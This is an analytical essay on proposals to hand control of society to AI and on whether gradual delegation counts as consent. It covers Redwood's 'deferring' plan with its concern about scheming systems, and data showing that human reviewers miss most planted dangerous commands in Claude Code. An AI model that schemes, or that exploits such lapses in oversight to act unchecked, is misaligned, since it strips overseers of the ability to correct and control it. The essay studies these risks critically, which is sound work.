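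Some supporters also find the result attractive. In Iain M. Banks's "Culture" novels, benevolent AI "Minds" run a civilisation without scarcity, and humans live well in their care. According to Parekh, Amodei once named the Culture as the closest picture of a good future. The novels persuasively depict a comfortable life, but Banks could decide that the Minds were benevolent, while the builders of a real system would have to find out whether it was.

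### Alexander's five versions

Alexander's essay presents five versions of a handover, which Parekh lists as Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God.

Kemalist AI is at the limited end of the range of proposals for handing over control. The name refers to Turkey, where army officers saw themselves as guardians of the secular republic founded by Mustafa Kemal Atatürk. They left daily government to elected politicians but removed governments they thought had betrayed the republic. An AI guardian on this model would let people govern themselves and intervene only if they went beyond certain limits.

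Judging by their names, the next three versions are an AI head of government, a legislature made up of AI systems, and an AI that only keeps the peace. (Political philosophers call a government that does little beyond preventing violence, theft and fraud a "night-watchman state".) In the fifth version, which goes furthest, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit", a line that Teslo quotes. Teslo thinks this is the version Alexander favours.

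A limited role doesn't make a handover safe. Whether people could dismiss the system matters at least as much as how broad its role is. After the Turkish army's coup in 1960, the new regime hanged the prime minister it had overthrown, Adnan Menderes. The officers claimed only to be guarding the republic, but nobody could overrule their judgement about when it needed guarding. An AI night watchman would need to be stronger than any army it might have to stop, so it would also be strong enough to do much more than keep watch. An AI president that left office after losing an election would have wide powers, but voters could take them away.

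Few proposals describe what a handover would look like in practice. Teslo had trouble finding any, and considers AI 2040, by prominent members of the AI safety community, the most concrete.

### Deferring to AI for lack of a better option

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* presents handing over control as a possible emergency measure rather than a route to utopia. Redwood is a nonprofit that studies, among other things, how to use AI systems safely even if they are misaligned. Redwood expects that as AI improves, people who insist on making every decision themselves will fall behind those who don't, and that at some level of capability, safeguards that assume the AI might be hostile will stop working. In an emergency, the best remaining option may then be to let AI systems manage the danger.

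Redwood calls this "deferring". In its full form, AI systems would do virtually all the work of building their successors, deal with threats such as rival AI projects and engineered diseases, and make the strategic decisions. For this to go well, Redwood thinks the systems must meet several conditions:

- they are not scheming against people;
- they are wise, capable and aligned even on confusing work that nobody can check properly, such as long-term strategy;
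- they remain corrigible, meaning that they accept correction from some group of people or an institution that people ultimately run;
- they are only slightly more capable than the job requires.

The last condition is there because cleverer systems, though they should do better work, are harder to oversee and more likely to scheme. Redwood points out that systems no cleverer than top human experts might still work more than 30 times as fast, which would be plenty to start with.

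Redwood doesn't expect the first systems to be perfect, but it hopes that good enough ones would make their successors more aligned and wiser, and that those successors would do the same for the next generation. It calls this a "basin of good deference", because water runs to the bottom of a basin from anywhere inside it. Redwood is fairly confident that something like this exists but unsure how it works or how hard it would be to get into. A system just outside the basin might pass on its faults instead.

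The systems would also need time. If each new generation needs three months of extra safety work but a reckless competitor is only two months behind, the systems must gain another month, perhaps by negotiating with the competitor or persuading governments to act. Redwood tentatively estimates that, after a good start, which is the hardest part, AI systems with about a month's lead would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. The essay mostly sets scheming aside as a separate problem, but possible hidden scheming is the main reason people who hold the seizure view distrust AI systems that behave well.

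Redwood wants people to keep the decisions that depend most on their values, such as how to govern the Earth in the long run. This is very different from Alexander's fifth version. But Redwood also says that under full deference people would be in trouble if the systems were badly misaligned. People could take power back only if the systems still let them, so full deference is a handover even though its supporters hope to reverse it.

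### Whether to wait

Redwood admits that deferring in a hurry would be hugely risky and would much rather have more time for safety work. A simple comparison shows when waiting would help. Let $a$ be the chance that a system would use its power well if people handed over today, and $a'$ the chance if they spent another year testing and improving it. Let $d$ be the chance of some other catastrophe during that year. If only the final outcome matters, waiting is better when

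$$(1-d)\,a' > a.$$

Suppose that a year's work would raise the chance of a successful handover from 70% to 90%. If the year carries a 5% risk of catastrophe, waiting gives an 85.5% chance of a good outcome and is clearly better. In an arms race with a 30% risk, waiting gives only 63%, so an immediate handover looks better. These numbers are invented, but they show why people who agree about the AI can disagree about when to hand over control, since they may differ on how dangerous it is to wait.

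The calculation also depends on who created the danger. If several companies are racing, each may correctly conclude that waiting is too dangerous, although all of them would be safer if they slowed down together. Because the calculation is based only on outcomes, it would justify a handover that nearly everyone opposed, as long as it was likely to turn out well.

### Where most people's consent would come in

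Teslo finds it hard to see what role "the consent of most of humanity" would have, or what democracy would mean after a handover. The fifth version begins once "we" have determined "to our own satisfaction" that an AI is aligned. If "we" means a few hundred researchers at one company, they would be deciding for eight billion people. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) describes handover as extremely unpopular with the public.

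A worldwide vote would be an improvement, but voters could give informed consent only if they knew what they were agreeing to. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that a godlike AI was benevolent. Voters would have to rely on experts, who might be relying on other AI systems.

The public's agreement to a handover might not be fully voluntary. A patient who accepts surgery because the only alternative is death has still consented, but a surgeon who had poisoned the patient could hardly use that consent as a defence. AI companies would be in a similar position if they built something that made handover the least bad choice and then asked the public to choose it.

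Voters may also lack the right to give away power permanently. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that people cannot sell themselves into slavery, because the only reason to honour such choices is respect for a person's freedom, which this one would end. A permanent handover would bind people who had not yet been born. Supporters could reply that nobody alive today chose the existing system of states, and that many people live under dictators. But dictators die and citizens sometimes overthrow them, so later generations have a chance to change rulers. They might not have that chance under an immortal and much more capable AI. A mandate that expired after ten years unless voters renewed it would avoid much of this problem, if the AI could be relied on to give up power.

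Teslo also dislikes what life would be like, and sees hardly any satisfying account of how people could remain useful to one another if AI did all the work. In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the blogger Zhou (2026) connects the grand visions with smaller losses, such as a speaker whose slides were full of words that Claude had obviously written. A friend of Zhou's who had never run Pokémon Blue had Claude improve a computer-assisted speedrun of the game, and had a new world record after a couple of days of prompts. A benevolent AI ruler could forbid itself to do such things, and some people might not miss doing them themselves, but Alexander's fifth version would leave that choice to the AI.

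### How many people support a handover

Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of the view, and that the share is higher among people in core jobs inside them. Teslo had moved to San Francisco three weeks before she published her essay. The estimate appears to rest on her conversations there and is not a survey result. The people she met so soon after arriving may have been unusually eager to talk about the end of human rule.

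The figure also combines enthusiasts with people who are resigned to a handover. Williams cites it as the share who support handover, but that label wouldn't fit the AI builder at the start of Teslo's essay, who expects a handover but doesn't prefer it. A useful survey would ask separately whether people expect a handover, whether they want one, and whether they would want one if they thought it could be avoided.

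### Whether a handover is inevitable

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover "the silent consensus". Ball said that people in the industry share the intuition that AI will come to run companies and governments because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. Ball added, "I detest the sense of inevitability." *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) is adapted from an October lecture at Harvard and notes that its views are not necessarily OpenAI's. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes the lecture at some length.

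Ball argues that someone who shared the consensus five or ten years ago and heard a description of today's AI would probably have predicted much more unemployment and disempowerment than there has been. This is a reasonable objection to confident timetables, but it is weaker evidence about the eventual outcome, because jobs may last until AI can do nearly everything and then disappear quickly. Ball accepts that the argument could prove wrong, and said that many basic principles of liberalism might have to be abandoned if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors.

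Competition also worries an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon". In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes roon's remark that it is "easy to be against handoff in principle", but that organisations have done well for decades by committing themselves to the future of machines. In roon's view, they end up giving more of themselves to that future, whatever their original goal. Mowshowitz also quotes Teslo, who says that some people in the industry want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop on their own. If that is right, the handover is inevitable only if nobody outside the industry intervenes.

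Mowshowitz opposes handover but knows of only one better alternative, which is not building superintelligent AI. He thinks the other proposals are either worse than handover or too unstable to last. He believes most AI companies know that handover would be a bad and unpopular solution but have no better one, and hope that somebody will find one, perhaps with the help of wiser AI.

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, has tried to describe an alternative. As Mowshowitz summarises it, people would use AI to monitor and control other AI. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and use that lead to keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak does not think this will happen on the current path. The plan would need a limit on how fast AI improves, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. Parekh has a looser alternative, in which billions of AI systems work for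 eight billion people and no AI system rules. That would avoid concentrating all power, but somebody would still have to stop the systems from combining, or one of them from outgrowing the rest.

Mowshowitz has identified a real gap in the opponents' case, but it doesn't follow that control should be handed over. Under his own alternative, a government that could stop everyone from building superintelligence would not need to hand over control. The two sides therefore disagree partly about AI and partly about whether governments could enforce such a ban.

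### The argument between the companies

On 25 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. Her sources said some employees had reached a consensus that people would, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. She also mentioned an old company slide, revealed in a lawsuit, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Anthropic told her that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

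Amodei called the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will "absurd". Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared government by AI to autocracy, which he said would not be justified even if it were more efficient. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report.

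That distinction fits most of the earlier remarks that Mills collected. In February Amodei said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, which could describe something as ordinary as an autopilot. He also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The distinction fits less well with a passage in his 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", which describes an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think it makes sense to reward in humans. Deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though Amodei offered this economy as one possibility and added that the AI's judgement could derive from human values.

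Williams doesn't believe the disavowal. He thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's own writing that Amodei supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have expressed support much more explicitly. Parekh cites a 2025 interview in listing Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown among people who expect a "handoff". But colleagues' statements are better evidence of the company's views than of Amodei's, and people can expect a handoff without wanting one. Mowshowitz found the disavowal consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest thing to a counterexample he could find was the slide, and he doubted that the company had fully approved it. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also rejected the silent consensus.

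Executives at other AI companies said much the same. Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea". The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) quotes him as saying it would be "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

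All these people have commercial interests. Altman, Ball and Barak work for OpenAI and Wang for Meta. Both companies compete with Anthropic, whose shares had begun trading a week before Amodei's post. Mowshowitz thinks the "top AI executives" in Mills's report mostly represent a position that OpenAI often promotes. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" for calling AI "just a tool" while building the same kind of product as everyone else. An executive who privately favoured a handover would also have good reason to deny it, so the denials are weak evidence of what anyone believes.

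The work companies let AI do is better evidence, and the most important case is AI research. Redwood's definition of deferring starts with AI systems that build their own successors. Amodei wrote that Anthropic doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to do this "fully autonomously" and that limits may be necessary, but The Straits Times points out that he did not say where to set them. Anthropic said in its filing for a stock market listing that each new version of Claude directly speeds up work on the next, and that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September.

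## Whether acceptance in small steps counts as consent

People could at least vote on a deliberate plan to hand control to AI. If control passes in small steps, there is no such plan, and anyone who claims that people agreed has to infer it from the fact that they used the services, raised no objection and stayed. Philosophers have argued for more than three centuries about whether this kind of conduct amounts to consent, because most governments have had little other evidence that their people consented.

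### Locke's highway and Hume's ship

In the *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), John Locke held that only a person's own consent can make them subject to a government. Few people formally promise to obey one, so Locke allowed consent to be tacit. He argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week or merely travels on its highways tacitly agrees to obey its laws. James Miller points out in *Consent* that express consent has to be informed and voluntary, but acquiescence is enough for tacit consent. By that standard, everyone who files a return with an automated tax office has agreed to be taxed by it.

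Locke also set limits on tacit consent. The duty to obey lasts only as long as the person enjoys the benefit, and someone who has consented only tacitly may sell their land and leave. Living quietly under a country's laws doesn't make anyone a permanent member of it. Parents can't bind their children, who decide for themselves when they come of age. So Locke's theory might cover an arrangement that people can leave, but not a permanent transfer of power.

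In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), David Hume doubted that most people can leave their country. He argued that a poor craftsman who speaks no foreign language and lives on his daily wages has no real choice about staying. Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship while asleep, who does not consent to the captain's rule by remaining on board when his only alternative is to jump into the sea and drown. Hume added that staying can express consent only if people believe the matter depends on their choice, and most people take their government for granted.

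Hume accepted that a foreigner who settles in a country, already knowing its ruler and laws, gives something like tacit consent. A company that tries an AI accountant for a year and could still rehire its old staff is in a similar position. Its employees' children may grow up in an economy with no human accountants. They are more like the man in Hume's example who was carried onto a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea.

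Chung and Schiff (2025), in *AI and the Social Contract*, apply the objection to governments that use AI. They argue that Locke's right to leave means nothing if people can't take part in society without automated tax filing, digital identity checks and welfare decisions made by algorithms. Emigrating wouldn't help much if other countries used the same systems.

Locke and Hume didn't face what *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls a "consent inference problem", in which a robot works out what its user wants and acts without asking. Someone who watches a robot lay the table every evening, and knows how to stop it, has arguably agreed to that. By Hume's standard, the same person hasn't agreed to anything the robot does without their knowledge, even if it has guessed their wishes correctly.

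### When each condition fails

Consent has to be informed, voluntary and given by someone entitled to give it. Consent to a lasting arrangement should also be revocable, so that people can correct earlier mistakes by withdrawing. These conditions fail at different stages in the country with the tax office.

| Stage | Information | Voluntariness | Revocability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system sorts returns | Ministers understand the task but not where it will lead | They could easily refuse | They could go back within weeks |
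| The system decides audits | Staff approve more cases than they can check | Refusing would mean slower and less accurate audits | Going back would be expensive |
| The system drafts tax rules | Nobody can tell a good draft from a bad one | Other departments and businesses depend on the system | Ministers keep only the legal right |
| A new generation inherits the system | Few people have known anything else | Nobody asks them | They would have to rebuild lost skills |

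Asking people to approve more steps wouldn't necessarily keep them informed. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that reviewers who get too many requests may stop checking them properly, and the office would then have more signatures on file even though people had really agreed to less. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* cites an experiment with 373 participants in which a robot's competence was the main reason people trusted it with tasks. People may likewise give a system authority because it is good at its job, without considering how much authority they meant to give. Being excellent at spotting suspicious tax returns doesn't show that a system should decide what a fair tax is.

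Competition makes later steps less voluntary than earlier ones. The first bank to automate its lending does so freely, but the last may have to automate or close. This pressure doesn't always invalidate consent, since a shopkeeper who matches a rival's prices isn't acting under duress. But it means that early adopters partly decide for everyone else.

People can lose the ability to withdraw consent without noticing. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) uses economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's 1997 distinction between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, which goes to whoever controls information and takes the initiative. An AI system that chooses which options a manager sees, and how to describe them, can gain real authority while the manager still signs every decision.

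From the first step, consent counts only if the person giving it is entitled to give it. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) asks whose consent should count when an AI agent affects bystanders who have never dealt with it. A finance minister is entitled to let software sort tax returns, but not to end the public's ability to change tax policy. Ministers do not gain that authority by making a hundred smaller decisions that they are entitled to make.

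### The self-torturer

Even one person who knows where each step leads can approve every step and hate the result. In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn (1990) imagined a man who wears a medical device that passes an electric current through his body. The device has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may stay at his current setting or receive $10,000 for going up by one, but he can never go back down. Before he decides, he may briefly try any setting.

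The man can't feel any difference between one setting and the next, so going up always seems better than staying: he is just as comfortable and has more money. But settings that are far apart do feel different. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in so much pain that he would gladly return it all to go back to 0. If $a \prec b$ means that he prefers $b$ to $a$, his preferences form a loop:

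$$0 \prec 1 \prec 2 \prec \dots \prec 999 \prec 1000 \prec 0.$$

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) explains that such preferences are intransitive. If they were transitive, someone who preferred each setting to the one before would also prefer setting 1,000 to setting 0. The man doesn't, so his agreement to a thousand steps is no evidence that he prefers the last setting to the first.

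One could still argue that he consented to the pain, since he knew exactly what it would feel like and nobody pressured him. Ministers who automate a tax office know much less. They can test the next system, but they can't experience what the country would be like after twenty years of such systems before they decide.

Philosophers have suggested several ways for the self-torturer to avoid disaster. Michael Bratman thinks a rational person would plan to stop at a certain point, and would keep to the plan because they would regret abandoning it. The man could also arrange a penalty for going further, or have someone physically stop him, as Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast.

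The philosophers Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer may not need a plan. They compare his aim of avoiding severe pain to a "vague project" such as writing a book. No single hour of work is essential to the book, so on any given afternoon there may be something better to do, but a writer who always does the better thing will never finish. To finish, the writer only has to work on enough afternoons. Similarly, the self-torturer has to stop early enough to avoid severe pain, even though no particular setting is the right place to stop.

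Keeping a government under human control is also a vague project, because no single act of delegation is likely to end that control. Officials who oppose a new system usually have to show that it would do harm, and often they can't. If Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, a government can reasonably turn down some systems that would be improvements, because it has to turn down enough systems to stay under human control.

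Comparing each setting with 0 instead of with the previous one also helps. If setting 40 feels the same as 0 but setting 41 doesn't, the man has found a difference between 40 and 41 that he couldn't feel by comparing them directly. A tax office could likewise test how many errors its staff can find without the system and compare the result with a test from before it bought the system. A comparison with last year's result might show almost no change.

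### Small decisions by many people

The self-torturer gets both the money and the pain, but when many people make the choices, each can benefit from their own decision and suffer mostly from everyone else's. The economist Alfred Kahn described this in his 1966 essay "The Tyranny of Small Decisions", which Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) summarises.

Kahn's example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. It was the only reliable way to reach the town in all weather, but it was slow and uncomfortable, so people travelled by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway lost too much business and ended the service in May 1959, to the dismay of its passengers. They had paid only for the journeys they made, and nobody had paid to keep a train available for snowstorms. Kahn observed that customers might have voted against the result of their separate choices if asked.

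Everyone may want an automated office to have experienced staff when the system fails, but on an ordinary day no manager saves money by keeping them.

In *Environmental Degradation and the Tyranny of Small Decisions*, the ecologist Odum (1982) found the same pattern in the loss of coastal marshes. Between 1950 and 1970, Connecticut and Massachusetts lost almost half of their marshes through hundreds of small conversions. Nobody planned this, and Odum thought the public would probably have chosen to keep the marshes. Similarly, developers and officials damaged the Florida Everglades by adding one canal, road, retirement village or well at a time.

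Kahn and Odum had to guess what people would have voted for. Some of Ithaca's travellers might have changed their minds about keeping the train if they had seen how much it would raise their taxes. Anyone who says the public would reject a gradual transfer of power to AI has the same problem, and would need to ask people about the whole transfer, including its benefits.

### A hundred offices

A simple example shows how separate decisions can produce a result that nobody wants. A government has a hundred offices, and each may hand one decision to AI, which is worth 1 to that office. If more than 60 offices do so, people can't recover control and every office loses 10, including those that refused. What an office should do depends on the others:

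| Other offices that hand over | Result for this office if it hands over | Result if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 59 or fewer | 1 | 0 |
| Exactly 60 | −9 | 0 |
| 61 or more | −9 | −10 |

An office does better by refusing only if exactly 60 others hand over. If all the offices hand over, each ends up with −9. An office that refused on its own would get −10, because the other 99 would still be far past the threshold. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no office can do better by changing only its own decision. The heads of all hundred offices could truthfully say they didn't regret their own choice, though they would all prefer that no office had handed over anything.

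Stopping at exactly 60 is also stable if everyone knows the threshold and has a reliable count of the offices that have handed over. Those 60 offices get 1 each and would lose it by withdrawing. The other 40 get nothing, but any that joined would end up with −9. The government as a whole gains 60, whereas it would lose 900 if all 100 handed over. Self-interest is enough to keep the number at 60, though the offices might rush to be among the first 60.

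The result is very different if nobody can see the threshold. Suppose the offices know only that the largest safe number is somewhere from 40 to 79, with each number equally likely, and they can't tell when they have passed it. The chance that any particular office's decision is the one that crosses the line is at most 1 in 40. Its expected loss is therefore at most

$$10 \times \tfrac{1}{40} = 0.25,$$

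which is much less than the 1 it gains. Every office hands over, and the total is certain to exceed the limit. A decision that costs its own office 0.25 on average costs the hundred offices together 25, but no office has to count the other 99.

An alarm that went off as soon as the offices crossed the line would not help much. If they decided in turn and heard nothing, they would know that the limit still lay ahead and that each new step was riskier than the last. After $m$ offices had handed over, for $m$ between 40 and 79, the risk from the next step would be

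$$\frac{1}{80-m}.$$

The offices would stop at 70, when the risk of the next step reached 1 in 10 and the expected loss equalled the gain. But there is a 75% chance that the alarm would have gone off before then, since 30 of the 40 possible limits are below 70. The offices need a warning before they reach the limit, or an agreement to stop at 40.

Delegation might even help people keep to a limit, at least when they know their goal. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups had to reach a goal in a game or risk a loss. Groups succeeded significantly more often when players chose or programmed a software agent to act for them.

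Real governments are more complicated than this example. Control of the army matters more than control of parking permits, and people would probably lose control gradually. But the main difficulty would remain if the harm from each decision fell mostly on others and nobody knew how much delegation was safe. The environmental scientist Donella Meadows described a similar uncertainty about piecemeal damage to nature when she wrote that "no one knows how many such holes the fabric can sustain".

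### Cars, markets and bureaucracies

Nobody voted to rebuild cities around cars. People bought cars one at a time, shops moved to places with parking, and eventually living without a car became hard. Markets and bureaucracies also grew without anyone approving them as a whole. If piecemeal acceptance can never make an arrangement legitimate, hardly any of the arrangements in modern life qualify.

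Hume argued that almost all governments began with conquest or usurpation. He pointed out that even in England's Revolution of 1688, a majority of a group of seven hundred decided who would rule nearly ten million people. He considered consent the best foundation for a government, but thought it so rare that governments must also have other foundations.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, notes that adults sometimes willingly enter relationships in which they give up authority, and that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself. Chin and colleagues add that people were losing partial control of their affairs long before advanced AI.

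Later generations can also revise what earlier ones accepted. Odum traced the smog of Los Angeles in the 1940s and 1950s to thousands of decisions to add one more factory or family car. California later set strict limits on exhaust fumes, and the air is now much cleaner, even with far more cars. Restoring the Everglades has been harder. In 1982, Odum could not see how to reverse the damage. Congress approved a restoration plan in 2000, and the work continues.

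These cases are good evidence that gradual change isn't illegitimate simply because nobody voted for it. But Californians could clean up their air because they still controlled the government that set the rules, and cars can't make rules. A bureaucracy is a closer comparison to AI, since officials draft rules and can be hard to overrule. But officials also retire, depend on others to pay them and have to live under the rules they write.

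Later approval may also be poor evidence of consent if the arrangement itself produced that approval. Hume noticed that people eventually accept a usurper's family as their rightful rulers because they think its long hold on power has given it the right to rule. Santa Clara University's *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* argues that AI could distort what people want through recommendations, nudges and addiction, so that choosing to depend on it would not be truly voluntary. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimate authority depends on people authorising it conditionally, but that few would feel qualified to reject the judgement of a system they believed to be superintelligent. A vote to keep such a system would mean little unless people could imagine voting against it and could remove it by doing so.

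### What would make a gradual transfer legitimate

A legitimate transfer wouldn't require everyone's agreement. Locke thought that was nearly impossible to get, because people fall ill, have work to do and disagree, so a community has to let the majority decide. People wouldn't have to approve every action either. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) points out that institutions already delegate by approving rules, and proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. The system may act freely inside the envelope and must ask at its edge. Outside it, the system must refer the matter to someone else or do nothing.

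Often a system can't be certain whether an action is inside the envelope. In that case it may take an action $a$ only if

$$\Pr(a \text{ is permitted}) \ge \alpha(R(a)),$$

where $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as seriousness rises. A tax office might require 90% confidence for a reminder letter and 99.9% for freezing a bank account. People who approve such a rule know fairly well what they are agreeing to.

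But a hundred carefully limited delegations could still add up to a loss of control. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) warns that the legitimacy AI gains through delegation is often procedural rather than substantive, and properly documented approval of every step would be an example. Somebody also has to decide how much to delegate in total. A parliament could keep a public list of the decisions it had given to AI and vote every few years on whether to lengthen it. Because nobody knows how much delegation would lead to a loss of control, the limit should be well below the lowest plausible estimate, even though this means giving up some real benefits.

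For systems that people can't avoid, Chung and Schiff propose safeguards that come as close as possible to consent. An automated tax system, for example, could give citizens time to examine and challenge major new rules before they took effect, though this is weaker than a right to refuse them.

Supporters of a transfer might reply that reasonable people would have agreed to it if asked. The philosopher John Rawls used a test of this kind, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their position in it. Chung and Schiff contrast this with Robert Nozick's view that an imaginary agreement doesn't give anyone permission to impose something on real people. Even Rawls's test would have to cover the whole transfer. Someone who didn't know whether they would own an AI company or lose their job to one might happily let software sort tax returns, but would have much more reason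 to worry about a system that nobody could remove.

Nobody can ask future generations for their consent, so they most need the ability to change the arrangement. If they will have that ability, a majority today can transfer power to AI systems as legitimately as it can set a speed limit. Locke held that parents cannot bind their children by their own agreements, and by that rule no majority today is entitled to make a transfer that later generations cannot change. To preserve their ability to change it, a government would have to pay officials to keep up skills they rarely used, and no single office has much reason to bear that expense.

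## Whether people notice what they delegate and can take it back

Paying officials to keep up skills they rarely use makes sense only if people lose such skills and somebody would notice when the officials were needed. Researchers have started to measure both, but mostly among programmers, doctors and people who ask chatbots for advice, so applying their evidence to a tax office or an army takes some guesswork.

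### Checking an agent's work

Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. Until August 2026, it required users to approve each action by default. Users approve 97% of these approval requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company suspects that many click without reading.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people notice what they delegate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands, and someone who never read them would approve 100%. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many of the dangerous commands people catch.

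Anthropic tested whether people notice what they approve, using 1,053 paid professional testers who knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Even if five people checked the same command independently, each with a 13.6% chance of catching it, all five would miss it 48% of the time.

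The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, so developers might be more careful with code they care about. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was replacing most permission requests with an automated check. It reports that this check caught far more of the same commands. But older research suggests that people are bad at spotting rare problems. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A more reliable AI system may therefore be harder to supervise, because its reviewers rarely see a mistake.

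People also follow bad advice on problems they could have solved alone. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, along with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct rating about 80% of the time. When it was deliberately wrong, the least experienced were correct about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Also in 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a business problem that GPT-4 tended to get wrong. About 84% of those working without AI solved it, compared with 60% to 70% of those who used the model.

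Today's models make fewer mistakes than GPT-4 did, so relying on them is often sensible. The experiments are still relevant to the seizure view, in which a misaligned system gives good advice for years and bad advice when it matters. Expertise partly protected the radiologists, but even the best of them did much worse when given a wrong suggestion.

### What experienced users do differently

Users of Claude Code do pay attention to some things, rejecting 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its requests to carry out individual actions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division in about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, with people making on average about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A good manager treats a trusted employee in roughly this way, but the pattern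 is less reassuring if the danger lies in the details. For example, a sensible plan to free up disk space can include a command that deletes the wrong files.

People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users do so in more than 40%. But experienced users interrupt it more often, in 9% of turns (the agent's work between one user message and the next), compared with 5% for new users.

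These users seem to have stopped approving actions in advance and instead step in when something goes wrong. That could be an improvement, because someone who reads the work as a whole may understand it better than someone who clicks through fifty approval requests. But it also leaves a great deal unexamined. A typical turn contains around ten actions, so a user who interrupts 9% of turns steps in about once every 110 actions. An interruption can also come too late, such as after the agent has deleted files.

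Some of the change may reflect convenience more than trust. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that users may have been adjusting default settings to suit themselves as they got to know the product. It also finds that people give agents less freedom than the agents could handle, which fits Dean Ball's argument that AI has disempowered people less than many expected. This gap means that people do not hand over every task as soon as a machine can do it.

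Knowing the subject helps most when something goes wrong. In the 400,000 sessions, an AI model rated each user's expertise in the task, so an accountant could count as an expert in accounting software without knowing how to code. When sessions ran into trouble, experts still reached a verified success in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. Novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of troubled sessions, compared with 5% to 7% for more knowledgeable users. Experts may have chosen different tasks, though the researchers compared sessions of similar type and value to reduce this problem. The result suggests that supervision will get worse if people lose the knowledge it depends on.

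### Advice about personal life

A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but someone who asks a chatbot whether to leave a partner has no comparable test. *Who's in Charge?* looks for signs of trouble in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might lead this person to believe that the forest is degraded scrubland, press them into putting economic growth first although they care more about the trees, or misstate their view when writing their comment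 to the planning authority.

The researchers could rarely tell from a transcript what someone truly values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They had AI models rate each conversation on a scale from "none" to "severe". On a test set, more than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's. About one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality, for instance because Claude confirmed a delusion about a government plot. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer.

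The rates were much higher for some subjects. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. Some users asked for the exact wording of messages to a romantic partner, sent them, and came back for the next one. The researchers also looked for evidence of actual harm, and found signs of a distorted belief taking hold in 0.048% of conversations and of a regretted action in 0.018%. The true rates are probably higher, since people who regret something may never return to tell the chatbot.

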